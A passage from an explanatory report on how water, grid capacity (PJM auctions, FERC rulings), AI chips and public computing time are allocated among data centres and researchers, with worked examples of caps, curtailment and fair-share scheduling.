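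The European Union requires data centres to report water usage effectiveness, which is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. Germany also requires reporting, and Singapore has a target of 2 litres for new sites. Like any benchmark per unit of output, this ratio does not limit total use. At 2 litres, 100 MW of servers could use 4.8 million litres a day, and 200 MW twice as much. A yearly average also hides hot days. Han and colleagues would have companies report the highest daily value in the year as well:

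peak effectiveness = highest daily value of (water consumed / computing energy used)

ITIF argues that governments can manage data centres' water use through better oversight and transparency, without halting construction. Reporting is cheaper than building new treatment works, and no cap can work without meters. But reporting limits water use only if someone adds up the figures and has the power to refuse the next applicant.

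### Bans and moratoriums

Akinade and colleagues cite moratoriums on new data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland, which the governments linked to pressure on water and energy. In Ireland, the main concern was electricity. A moratorium is simple to enforce and gives officials time to measure the available supply. But it limits the number of sites rather than the water they use. Existing sites may be able to expand within their contracts, and developers may move to a neighbouring area that draws on the same river.

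Denying data centres water for cooling is more precise than blocking their construction. After Uruguay's worst drought in 70 years and public protests, Google switched a planned data centre there to air cooling. The original design would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Southern Nevada's ban on evaporative cooling in new developments has a similar effect. It is close to a cap, because it keeps new demand for cooling water near zero however many sites developers build. But the ban is rigid, applying both on mild days with water to spare and on days when the grid is about to fail.

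Companies could respond more flexibly if water and power authorities planned together. A site with both kinds of cooling can evaporate water when power is scarce and use dry cooling when water is scarce. On a sunny day, for example, it might use spare solar power for dry cooling at noon and save its water for the evening. This works less well in a long heatwave, when water and power are both scarce. Companies could then move some computing to another region. In a 2015 simulation, an algorithm that moved work between data centres according to water scarcity cut total water use by about 20 per cent at little cost.

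### What a cap would look like

Of these arrangements, only a firm refusal to promise more than a fixed amount of water limits the total. A utility does this for a while when its capacity runs out, but usually without a plan for who gets the remaining capacity. A market in water rights can move rights from farms or factories to data centres, as in the basins with caps, but somebody has to set the total first and count consumption as well as withdrawal.

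Suppose a town can deliver 10 million gallons of water on its peak day. Its existing customers use 7 million, and it keeps 1 million in reserve for fires and breakdowns. It could cap data centres at the remaining 2 million. If two companies each want 1.5 million, first come, first served would give the first company 1.5 million and the second 0.5 million. Equal tradable shares would give each company 1 million, enough to cool two-thirds of its servers by evaporation on the hottest days, and each could cool the rest with dry coolers. If one company's servers can be cooled with warm liquid, it needs less water and can sell part of its share to the other.

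The town could enforce this with few meters, and it could restrict the flow to a site that exceeded its share. If the companies later pay for another 2 million gallons per day of treatment capacity, the peak-day limit can rise, but only if a separate limit on yearly consumption protects the river or aquifer. A basin-wide authority would have to set the yearly limit, because the next town downstream may be making the same promises.

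A water cap also increases the load on the grid. In the earlier example of a site with 100 MW of servers, dry cooling adds between 12 and 58 MW on the hottest afternoons. If each company has to use dry coolers for a third of its servers, each will draw about 4 to 19 MW more when other customers' air conditioners are running hardest.

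## How grid capacity is allocated to data centres

PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. PJM decides which power stations run from minute to minute and plans transmission lines, but it does not own the stations or sell electricity to households. It also holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years, and it could not buy enough in the last two.

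### A reserve that all customers share

Grid operators hold spare generating capacity because some power stations will break down and some days will be hotter or colder than forecast. All customers share this reserve. If several stations fail on a cold morning, it keeps hospitals, houses and data centres running. If it runs out, operators usually cut off one neighbourhood after another, regardless of who caused the shortage.

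PJM's figures imply a peak demand of about 166,000 MW in 2028/29. A new 1,000 MW campus would add 0.6 per cent to that. If blackouts fell evenly on all customers, the campus would bear only about 0.6 per cent of the loss of reliability it caused, and probably even less, since most data centres have backup generators.

Refusing the campus is difficult because local utilities generally have a duty to serve new customers, and PJM then has to find capacity for whatever they connect. States also have a reason to welcome data centres, because a state keeps the tax revenue while the loss of reliability is spread across the region.

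### How PJM buys capacity

PJM first forecasts peak demand for the year it is buying for, which runs from June to May. It then calculates the reserve margin needed to limit shortages to an average of one day in ten years, which was 20 per cent for 2028/29. Owners of power stations offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. All the accepted stations in an area receive the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day, for promising to be available. They earn separate income from the electricity they generate.

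PJM counts each power station at less than its full output, to allow for the risk that it will not be running when the grid needs it most. It calls this figure unforced capacity. Some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction, and PJM adds that to the total.

This table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year | Price per MW per day | Target reserve margin | Margin obtained |
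|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

For 2027/28, PJM was 6,623 MW short of its requirement by its first count, or 6,516 MW according to the later report. For 2028/29, it needed 156,013 MW of unforced capacity and obtained 149,182 MW, leaving it 6,831 MW short. The 2028/29 shortfall is about the capacity needed to serve seven campuses of 1,000 MW each. According to PJM (2026), such a shortage means running the grid with smaller reserves and more risk, though not necessarily blackouts.

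Part of the shortage comes from a stricter standard. The 14.7 per cent margin for 2028/29 equals PJM's target in 2021/22. PJM has since changed how it rates the reliability of power stations, which also makes prices before and after 2025/26 hard to compare. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own version of the model. Even so, the grid's spare capacity, like the safe yield of an aquifer, is an estimate that depends on the model used.

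Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Much of this is a transfer from customers to the owners of existing power stations, which is different from the waste in Gordon's fishery. Households still pay more because other users have arrived. In theory, the high price should also attract new power stations.

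### What a price cap does in a shortage

After prices jumped, PJM and the governors of its states agreed to limit them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity and transmission between states, approved a cap and a floor in 2025. It extended them in April 2026 to cover auctions up to 2029/30. For 2028/29 the cap was $325 and the floor $175.

PJM calculated that without the cap, the price in the 2028/29 auction would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the total bill $13.3 billion higher, but PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more. The extra cost would have been more than $170 million per additional megawatt for a single year. The auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, too late for most developers to build a station in response. PJM had also already accepted nearly everything on offer. It turned down only 1,277 MW,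 about 870 MW of which was winter capacity with no matching summer capacity.

The cap therefore saved customers a lot of money with very little loss of reliability in that auction. Its longer-term effect could be worse. PJM's own report says that a cap can reduce investment, and the calculation assumes that owners would have made the same offers without one. A developer who expects governments to step in whenever prices rise will count on lower earnings, even for years without a cap. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

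Higher prices might not discourage data centres much either. Each megawatt of peak demand in 2028/29 requires 0.94 MW of unforced capacity, so a 1,000 MW campus would account for about $112 million a year in capacity costs at the capped price and $190 million at the uncapped price. Meta's similar campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will cost more than $10 billion. If the price cannot rise, and a higher one might not deter the largest users anyway, there has to be another way to determine who goes without power in a shortage. At present, all customers share that risk.

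### Who can say no

In November 2025 the market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse large loads it cannot serve reliably. The monitor wanted data centres to wait in a queue until there was enough generating capacity and transmission to serve them. The queue would have limited total demand on the grid, as a moratorium on new wells limits pumping from an aquifer.

FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), the commission found that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without the authority to reject large loads. Reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but not to fix it. FERC added that the complaint raised very important issues, which it was addressing in other cases.

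The complaint divided groups that usually agree. Consumer advocates from five states supported it, saying that without such a power, PJM's review of new connections is little more than a rubber stamp. Data-centre companies, utilities and power station owners opposed it, as did two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which found it too vague and feared it would intrude on states' powers. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM has no way to control demand growth but rejected "rationing" as the answer. New Jersey's utility regulator argued that states could not deal with the problem alone, because a data centre in one state affects costs and reliability in the others.

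PJM's board preferred to let large loads connect on conditions. Under the plan it sent to FERC in the summer of 2026, a new data centre could either bring its own new generating capacity or connect without it and have PJM cut its power first when supply was tight. This resembles prior appropriation of water, with new data centres as the junior rights holders. Existing customers would have kept their full supply, and a developer that wanted to connect quickly could have accepted the risk of power cuts.

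FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate the service that utilities give their own customers, and a rule about which customers lose power first comes close to regulating that service. Federal law forbids grid operators to treat similar customers differently without good reason. A new data centre uses no more of the reserve than an old one of the same size, so PJM would need a good argument for cutting off only the new one.

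FERC kept two small parts of the plan, according to *Strike Two* (2026), a report in the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News. The decision leaves the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state can require its own utilities to disconnect data centres first. But as with the two counties above one aquifer, a state that acts alone may lose data centres to neighbours that still draw on the same reserve.

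In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and other regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them, and they replied on 16 November. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). At present a utility can promise power to a data centre without knowing which new stations will be ready in time. A joint review would show any shortfall before anyone starts building, but would not by itself give anyone the power to refuse a customer. Other operators' proposals dealt with flexible demand, data centres that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. FERC has yet to rule on any of the proposals.

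### The auction due in December 2026

PJM plans to hold its next capacity auction, for 2029/30, on 9 December 2026, but the market monitor and consumer advocates have asked for a delay. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports that advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the request to FERC in late November, after PJM's board rejected it. The advocates want a separate auction for data centres, so that the companies pay for the capacity they need and households do not pay for data centres that may never be built.

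PJM replied that its forecasts always involve uncertainty and that FERC could not settle such a large change in under two weeks. PJM's board chair, Paula Conboy, added that leaving out data centres could mean buying less capacity and weaken reliability, and that the price cap already protects customers. Both sides have a point. If the data centres arrive and nobody has bought capacity for them, they will use the reserve that other customers have paid for. A separate auction would work only if PJM or the states could limit data centres to the capacity they had bought, and FERC has so far refused PJM that kind of authority.

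### Buying capacity outside the auction

PJM also wants to buy new capacity directly, in what it calls a backstop procurement. It first aimed for 6,800 MW, roughly the shortfall in the 2028/29 auction. PJM said the plan's success would depend on the states protecting their retail customers from the cost (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The main dispute is over who pays if the expected data centres do not come. If PJM signs long contracts with new power stations for 6,800 MW and only half of the data centres appear, somebody still has to pay for the other 3,400 MW. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that PJM's plan could cost the state's customers up to $562 million (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In September FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how PJM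 would divide the cost. PJM then postponed the purchase, which it had meant to begin on 30 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

By early November most of the need for the purchase seemed to have disappeared. Utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large loads, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might now buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Making the first purchase on schedule might have committed customers to more than ten times the capacity needed under the new forecasts. The lower forecasts could also be wrong, and such a large change makes it hard to trust either set.

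### Service that can be interrupted

A data centre that can use less power in the tightest hours needs a smaller share of the reserve. PJM has long paid customers who promise to cut their use when asked, an arrangement called demand response. Demand response supplied about 7,000 MW in the 2028/29 auction, or 5 per cent of the total. That was slightly less than the year before, even though the price was at the cap.

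FERC has created other options for data centres built beside a power station. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer two new kinds of contract, described in FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025). A firm contract lets the data centre take up to a fixed amount from the grid at any time, while a non-firm contract lets the grid operator interrupt the supply. A third, temporary service lets a data centre connect with interruptible supply while it waits for the upgrades needed to serve it fully, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC set terms for all three in June 2026.

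The December order also dealt with a form of free riding. Some customers with their own generators could subtract that generation from their demand when PJM worked out how much capacity they needed. But if those generators broke down, the customers drew on the same reserve as everyone else. FERC found that this shifted costs onto other customers and told PJM to change the rule.

### A campus that can shed a quarter of its load

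Suppose a campus normally draws 1,000 MW but can shed 25 per cent of that in the tightest hours of the year. It could then claim to need only 750 MW of firm capacity. At the 2028/29 price, this would cut its yearly capacity cost from $112 million to $84 million.

If the campus sheds 250 MW for 100 hours a year, it gives up 25,000 megawatt-hours, about 0.3 per cent of its yearly use. But if the buildings and chips cost $40 billion and last five years on average, each hour of the whole campus costs about $900,000. Leaving a quarter of it idle for 100 hours would then cost $23 million, a little less than the saving, while 125 hours would cost slightly more. The campus would lose less if it could postpone some of the work instead of cancelling it, or use batteries.

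Connecting earlier could bring a much larger gain. On the same figures, leaving a finished campus without power for a year wastes $8 billion. A company might therefore agree to many more hours of curtailment than the capacity price alone would justify, if that got it connected sooner.

Flexibility also lets more users share the grid. If a region has 3,000 MW to spare at its peak, it can serve three 1,000 MW campuses that need constant full power, or four that can each cut their use by a quarter. The four would draw 4,000 MW most of the time and cut back whenever less than that was available. A cutback might last three hours on a summer afternoon, which batteries could cover, but it could last for days in a cold spell.

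Counting each campus as 750 MW also depends on the campuses keeping their promise to cut back. If all four fail to do so, the grid is 1,000 MW short when power is scarcest. The grid operator could allow for this by giving less credit for flexibility. A campus that manages the full cut nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, cuts its load by an average of 225 MW, so it should count as 775 MW. Even 775 MW is too low if the campuses tend to fail together, for example because they run similar software or their owners are racing to finish new AI models. The cuts would be more reliable if each campus had a meter and a switch that the utility controlled.

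### How flexible data centres are

In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI reduced the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25 per cent for three hours during peak demand. It slowed or paused jobs that could wait and kept the more urgent ones running. The trial shows that AI computing can use less power when the grid is strained, but a 1,000 MW campus is thousands of times larger than the cluster tested. A company answering users' requests can't postpone them for three hours, although it might send some of them to another region. Training a large model is easier to pause, but pausing it stops thousands of chips at once.

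Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could absorb about 76 GW of new demand if the new loads gave up an average of 0.25 per cent of their yearly energy. They looked for room below the highest demand each grid had already served. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks in the transmission network, which already delay new data centres in central Ohio. It also assumes that the grids can still meet their old peaks comfortably, which is doubtful in PJM. The 76 GW is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an amount that utilities could promise today.

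### Requests for projects that may never exist

A developer looking for a site has good reason to apply to several utilities and build wherever power comes first. If one company asks three utilities in PJM's territory for 1,000 MW each and all three include the request in their forecasts, PJM's requirement rises by about 2,800 MW of unforced capacity instead of 940 MW. A real project behind the duplicate requests may have to wait longer, and households may pay for capacity that nobody will use.

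A deposit discourages duplicate applications only if the developer can lose it. Suppose that a utility asks for $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW campus. If the utility refunds the deposit when a developer withdraws, five applications cost only the interest on $250 million. If it keeps the deposit, the four unused applications cost $200 million. That would strongly deter a speculator with no customer, but it is only 2 per cent of the price of a $10 billion campus. The largest companies may think it is worth paying to be able to choose among five grid connections.

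Minimum payments can do more to deter developers from requesting capacity for spare sites. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay each month for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they signed up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes it very expensive to keep a second site in reserve. The rules probably caused much of the sharp fall in requests there.

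A developer who owns land and has paid a deposit may still hold a place in the queue for years while looking for a customer. If the utility sets a deadline for starting construction, it can take back the place of a developer who misses it and offer the capacity to someone else. A strict deadline can be unfair if the utility's own transmission line causes the delay, so the time allowed should be counted only from when the connection is ready.

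### Texas, Ireland and the Netherlands

Most of Texas has its own grid, which trades so little with other states that FERC has limited power over it. A 2025 state law could therefore do what PJM could not and require new loads of 75 MW or more to accept disconnection in an emergency before the grid operator cuts off other customers. Developers must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which discourages duplicates. The law does not limit total demand. In 2026, regulators approved a first process for studying large requests in batches.

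Ireland went further, because data centres used 22 per cent of its metered electricity in 2024. From 2021 new data centres found it almost impossible to get a grid connection around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced this unofficial moratorium with a rule that new data centres must provide on-site or nearby generators or batteries able to match their full demand. They must also get 80 per cent of their yearly electricity from new renewable sources in Ireland, after a period allowed for building those sources. The rule resembles the "bring your own capacity" part of PJM's plan, but Ireland's regulator is national and doesn't share its powers with 13 states.

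Since 2024, the Netherlands has barred data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and draw 70 MW or more, except in two places. Smaller ones can still apply, but in much of the country the grid is full and new users join a waiting list. The list is first come, first served, except that grid operators may move up projects that serve important public needs. The national transmission operator also sells contracts that guarantee power for only 85 per cent of the hours in a year, which lets some users connect without adding to peak demand.

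Only the Dutch rules rely mainly on keeping users out. The Irish rule lets newcomers add capacity at their own expense, and the Texas law lets newcomers connect but gives them less protection. Each country or state could choose its own approach because one authority had power over both the grid and its customers.

### How soon new supply can arrive

A power grid is easier to enlarge than an aquifer. If every data centre added as much reliable capacity to the grid as it used, the shared reserve would not shrink. Growth would then depend on how quickly companies can build power stations and whether transmission lines can carry the power to the data centres.

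Recent auctions suggest that new generating capacity is slow to arrive. PJM obtained 3,733 MW more in the 2028/29 auction than in the previous one, but only 525 MW of the increase came from new power stations and improvements to existing ones. Much of the rest came from changes in how PJM rates existing stations, and from stations that had not taken part in the previous auction. Battery capacity more than doubled, to 478 MW, but was still only about 0.3 per cent of the total capacity obtained.

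PJM expects that demand from data centres could grow by 70 GW by 2038, or about 6 GW a year. To speed up supply, it has created a fast track, approved by FERC in June 2026, for up to ten large power projects a year. Ten stations of 500 MW each would add 5 GW a year, not quite enough to match that growth even if no old stations closed. Since June PJM has also been matching data-centre companies with developers willing to build under contracts that often last ten years or more. These contracts give developers secure income, which a capped yearly auction does not.

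Companies that bring their own power will compete for equipment. Three manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and each can expand only gradually. A rule that every data centre must bring new capacity could therefore leave some companies waiting for turbines instead of waiting for the utility. Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build, but PJM gives them less credit for each megawatt because they may not be available throughout a long winter shortage.

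Transmission lines can take even longer to build. In central Ohio, new data centres must wait for a line until around the end of 2031, no matter how many power stations developers build elsewhere. For the next few years, then, most of the capacity that data centres can share will be what the grid already has, plus whatever they can free up by using power flexibly.

Building too many power stations is also possible. A gas-fired station can run for 30 years or more, while an AI company may replace its chips after five and move its work to another region. If demand is lower than expected, whoever signed the contracts will pay for the unused stations. A data-centre company has much more reason to forecast its needs carefully if it has signed for its own supply than if 67 million other people will pay.

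## How AI chips and public computing time are allocated

A developer that has secured water and power for a data centre still needs accelerators, and in late 2026 suppliers cannot fill all their orders. Nvidia, the largest supplier, designs accelerators but has other companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished accelerators.

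### Factories, packaging and memory

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in a 2026 earnings call covered by t.media that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Among the factories already well advanced, TSMC's second in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra one in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

A new generation of chips takes longer to bring into production than a new factory. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company needs five to seven years to develop its next manufacturing process, build the capacity and reach high volumes. TSMC is also converting equipment that makes older chips, which is the quickest way to increase the supply of advanced ones.

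Wei said in the same call that packaging capacity is so tight that it limits customers' growth. Demand for TSMC's main packaging method is growing by about 80 per cent a year, and the company is trying to triple its capacity. At that rate, demand would triple in less than two years. Wei welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more processors.

The memory shortage may last longest. SK hynix has effectively sold all its HBM and ordinary working memory through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation, and customers want more than twice what it can supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Newer kinds of HBM use larger chips with more wiring, so a factory produces fewer chips.

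Some customers are responding to the memory shortage by using shorter stacks, so that the same number of memory chips can equip more accelerators. For example, 96 chips make eight stacks of twelve layers or twelve stacks of eight. The shorter stacks are enough for 50% more accelerators, but each accelerator has a third less memory unless the individual chips hold more. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

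These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts. TSMC has at least backed its forecast with money, raising its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. SK hynix is more cautious and will open its new factories in stages, installing equipment only as demand requires.

### How makers choose their customers

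At current prices TSMC has more orders than it can fill, so it works out with its customers how to divide the wafers, the discs of silicon on which it makes chips. It could instead raise its prices until customers wanted no more than it can make. Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that customers could not survive such an increase.

This gives customers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two companies each need 100 chips and the maker has 100 to divide in proportion to orders. If both are honest, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. If both order 200, each gets 50 again, but the maker now sees demand for 400 chips and may build too many factories. Wei described a milder version of the problem, in which "all the truth together is not a truth" because every customer gives an honest but ambitious forecast.

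TSMC therefore checks whether customers' data centres are actually being built, so that its chips do not end up in storage, and has sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and construction. Few water or power utilities examine applicants as closely. Even after allowing for power and customers' finances, TSMC finds that demand exceeds supply and expects a tighter market in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

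Memory makers rely more on contracts. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits, which make it costly to exaggerate their needs. Samsung has ten such customers, is negotiating with ten more, and wants long-term contracts to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity in 2030. The drawback, much as with senior water rights, is that a company founded in 2028 may find that older companies have already reserved most of the supply.

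Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Memory probably made up more than half of the $279 billion, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* appeared with the previous quarter's results. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. The commitments are more than 13 times that amount, or over three years of purchases at the present rate, though Nvidia will probably use the supply sooner because its sales are growing fast. A smaller chip designer would struggle to reserve as much.

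Nvidia also has about $150 billion of commitments to its own customers, going by the $540 billion total in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). In an earlier example, Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy computing time that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell to others. secwatch.observer also lists CoreWeave among the five cloud companies already receiving Nvidia's newest system. Backing some customers financially gives Nvidia an interest in which of them grow, but this does not show that it favours them when it allocates chips.

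### Export controls as quotas

Governments also decide who gets chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since 2022. In January 2025 it announced a rule limiting sales to most of the world. The rule would have let 18 allies buy freely and limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced GPUs each through 2027. The next administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main limits took effect.

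A January 2026 rule was closer to a proportional quota. It allowed case-by-case sales of some older accelerators to China, but capped the computing power a company could send there at half of what it sold of the same product in the United States. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) mentions newer American rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia in November. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its forecast for the current quarter.

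When chipmakers have sold everything they can produce, a ban on sales to one country mostly changes who gets the chips. Unlike some proposed legal caps, it does not limit the world's total computing power. Buyers elsewhere gain, at least for a while. The excluded country has more reason to build its own chip factories, and its companies may be able to rent AI chips abroad unless the rules also cover cloud services.

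### Why chips are not a commons

Chip makers are earning very large rents, whereas open access would leave none, as in Gordon's fishery. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83 trillion won on revenue of 105 trillion, a margin of 80 per cent. Weak competition among three memory makers may explain part of this profit, but it would be impossible if anyone could take memory freely.

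Large buyers still cause problems for others. Wei said higher component prices were hurting price-sensitive consumer products. But these higher prices, like high capacity prices on the grid, mostly transfer money to suppliers rather than waste resources.

The more serious concern is concentration. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the latest quarter, $60.1 billion of it to the largest cloud companies. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United States hosted around 75 per cent of high-performance AI computing in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI clusters in operation.

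Companies seem unlikely to hoard finished chips deliberately, because it costs so much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A company that left the centre's chips idle for a year to keep them from rivals would give up more than $2 billion, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. Using the chips would keep them from rivals just as well. Reserving future supply is a cheaper way to shut out a competitor, because the buyer initially pays only a deposit.

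Chips can also sit idle when a company has no building with power ready for them. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings near power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this could become more common as companies commit to delivery dates years ahead. A company that reserves chips, power and buildings separately can end up with too much of one and too little of another.

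Chips that are running may also do less than they could. Myeongjae Jeon and colleagues found in 2019 that GPUs assigned to jobs in a Microsoft cluster were busy only about half the time on average. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it used 38 to 43 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity for arithmetic. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because processors have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Neither figure is evidence of hoarding, but better software could add a lot of computing power without new chips.

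### Public supercomputers

Publicly funded computing is closer to a common-pool resource, because researchers usually pay nothing for computing time. But it is easy to exclude people, since every user needs an account.

Europe's largest public system, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, allocates part of the computing time on JUPITER and several other machines. In 2025 it opened an access scheme for companies. It processes small requests quickly, in order of arrival, while experts review requests for more than 50,000 GPU-hours. This makes sense because a full review of a small request might cost more than the computing time is worth.

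In 2024 a European contest for start-ups building large AI models drew 94 proposals, and judges chose four winners to share 8 million GPU-hours. Each winner's 2 million hours equal about 230 GPUs running for a year. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025. That many chips running together provide 2 million chip-hours in 20 hours, and they are faster than the GPUs offered in the contest.

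The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme allocates up to 60 per cent of the time on the department's largest supercomputers, including Frontier, which has nearly 38,000 GPUs. INCITE chose 81 projects for 2025. Reviewers judge both a proposal's scientific merit and whether its software can use these machines well. A team with a good idea may therefore lose to one whose code is better adapted, which reduces wasted computing time but favours experienced groups.

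The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, pools computing time from government agencies and companies instead of running a single machine of its own. Reviewers match projects to the contributed time. By September 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams. The first call for proposals gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, so computing time was rationed partly by topic. Contributors choose how much time to give, and may give less when they could sell it at a high price.

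Europe also wants to support much larger clusters, called AI gigafactories. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later no construction had begun. Until more computing capacity is built, better selection rules can only change which few teams get access. Even a small pool of computing time can benefit many people if the results are public. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputer time to build an openly licensed language model.

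### Sharing a cluster

Many university clusters use fair-share scheduling, which moves a group down the queue after heavy use. A common formula in Slurm, a widely used scheduling program, is

F = 2^(−U/S)

where S is the group's share of the cluster, U is its recent share of total use, and F is a score that helps set its priority. A group entitled to 10 per cent of the cluster scores 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used 10 per cent and 0.25 if it has used 20 per cent. Older use counts for less as time passes. If nobody else is waiting, even a group with a low score can run its jobs, so the rule does not leave chips idle to preserve unused quotas.

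Companies also have to divide chips among their own teams, and an internal promise may be hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

Fair-share scheduling is harder when jobs need several resources in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for this, usually called DRF. A user's dominant resource is the one of which they take the largest share, and DRF aims to equalise those shares across users.

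Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 11 per cent of the processors and 22 per cent of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 33 per cent of the processors and 6 per cent of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

The scheduler lets whoever has the smaller dominant share start the next task. If B starts one task, its share is 33 per cent. A then starts two, which brings it to 44 per cent. B starts another and reaches 67 per cent, and A starts a third and also reaches 67 per cent. All 9 processors are now in use, and 4 GB of memory is left over.

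A runs three tasks and B runs two. If each had received half of the cluster, A could have run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, counting fractions, so both gain by sharing. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that, in their model, no user would ever do better with an equal share of every resource. They also proved that a user cannot get more by lying about what its tasks need, that no user would prefer another user's allocation, and that no user can have more unless another has less.

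Simpler rules can lack these properties. One such rule adds up each user's shares of all the resources and makes the totals equal. On a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, one user's tasks might each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and another's 1 processor and 2 GB. The rule would let the first user run 15 tasks, but half the cluster would be enough for 17.

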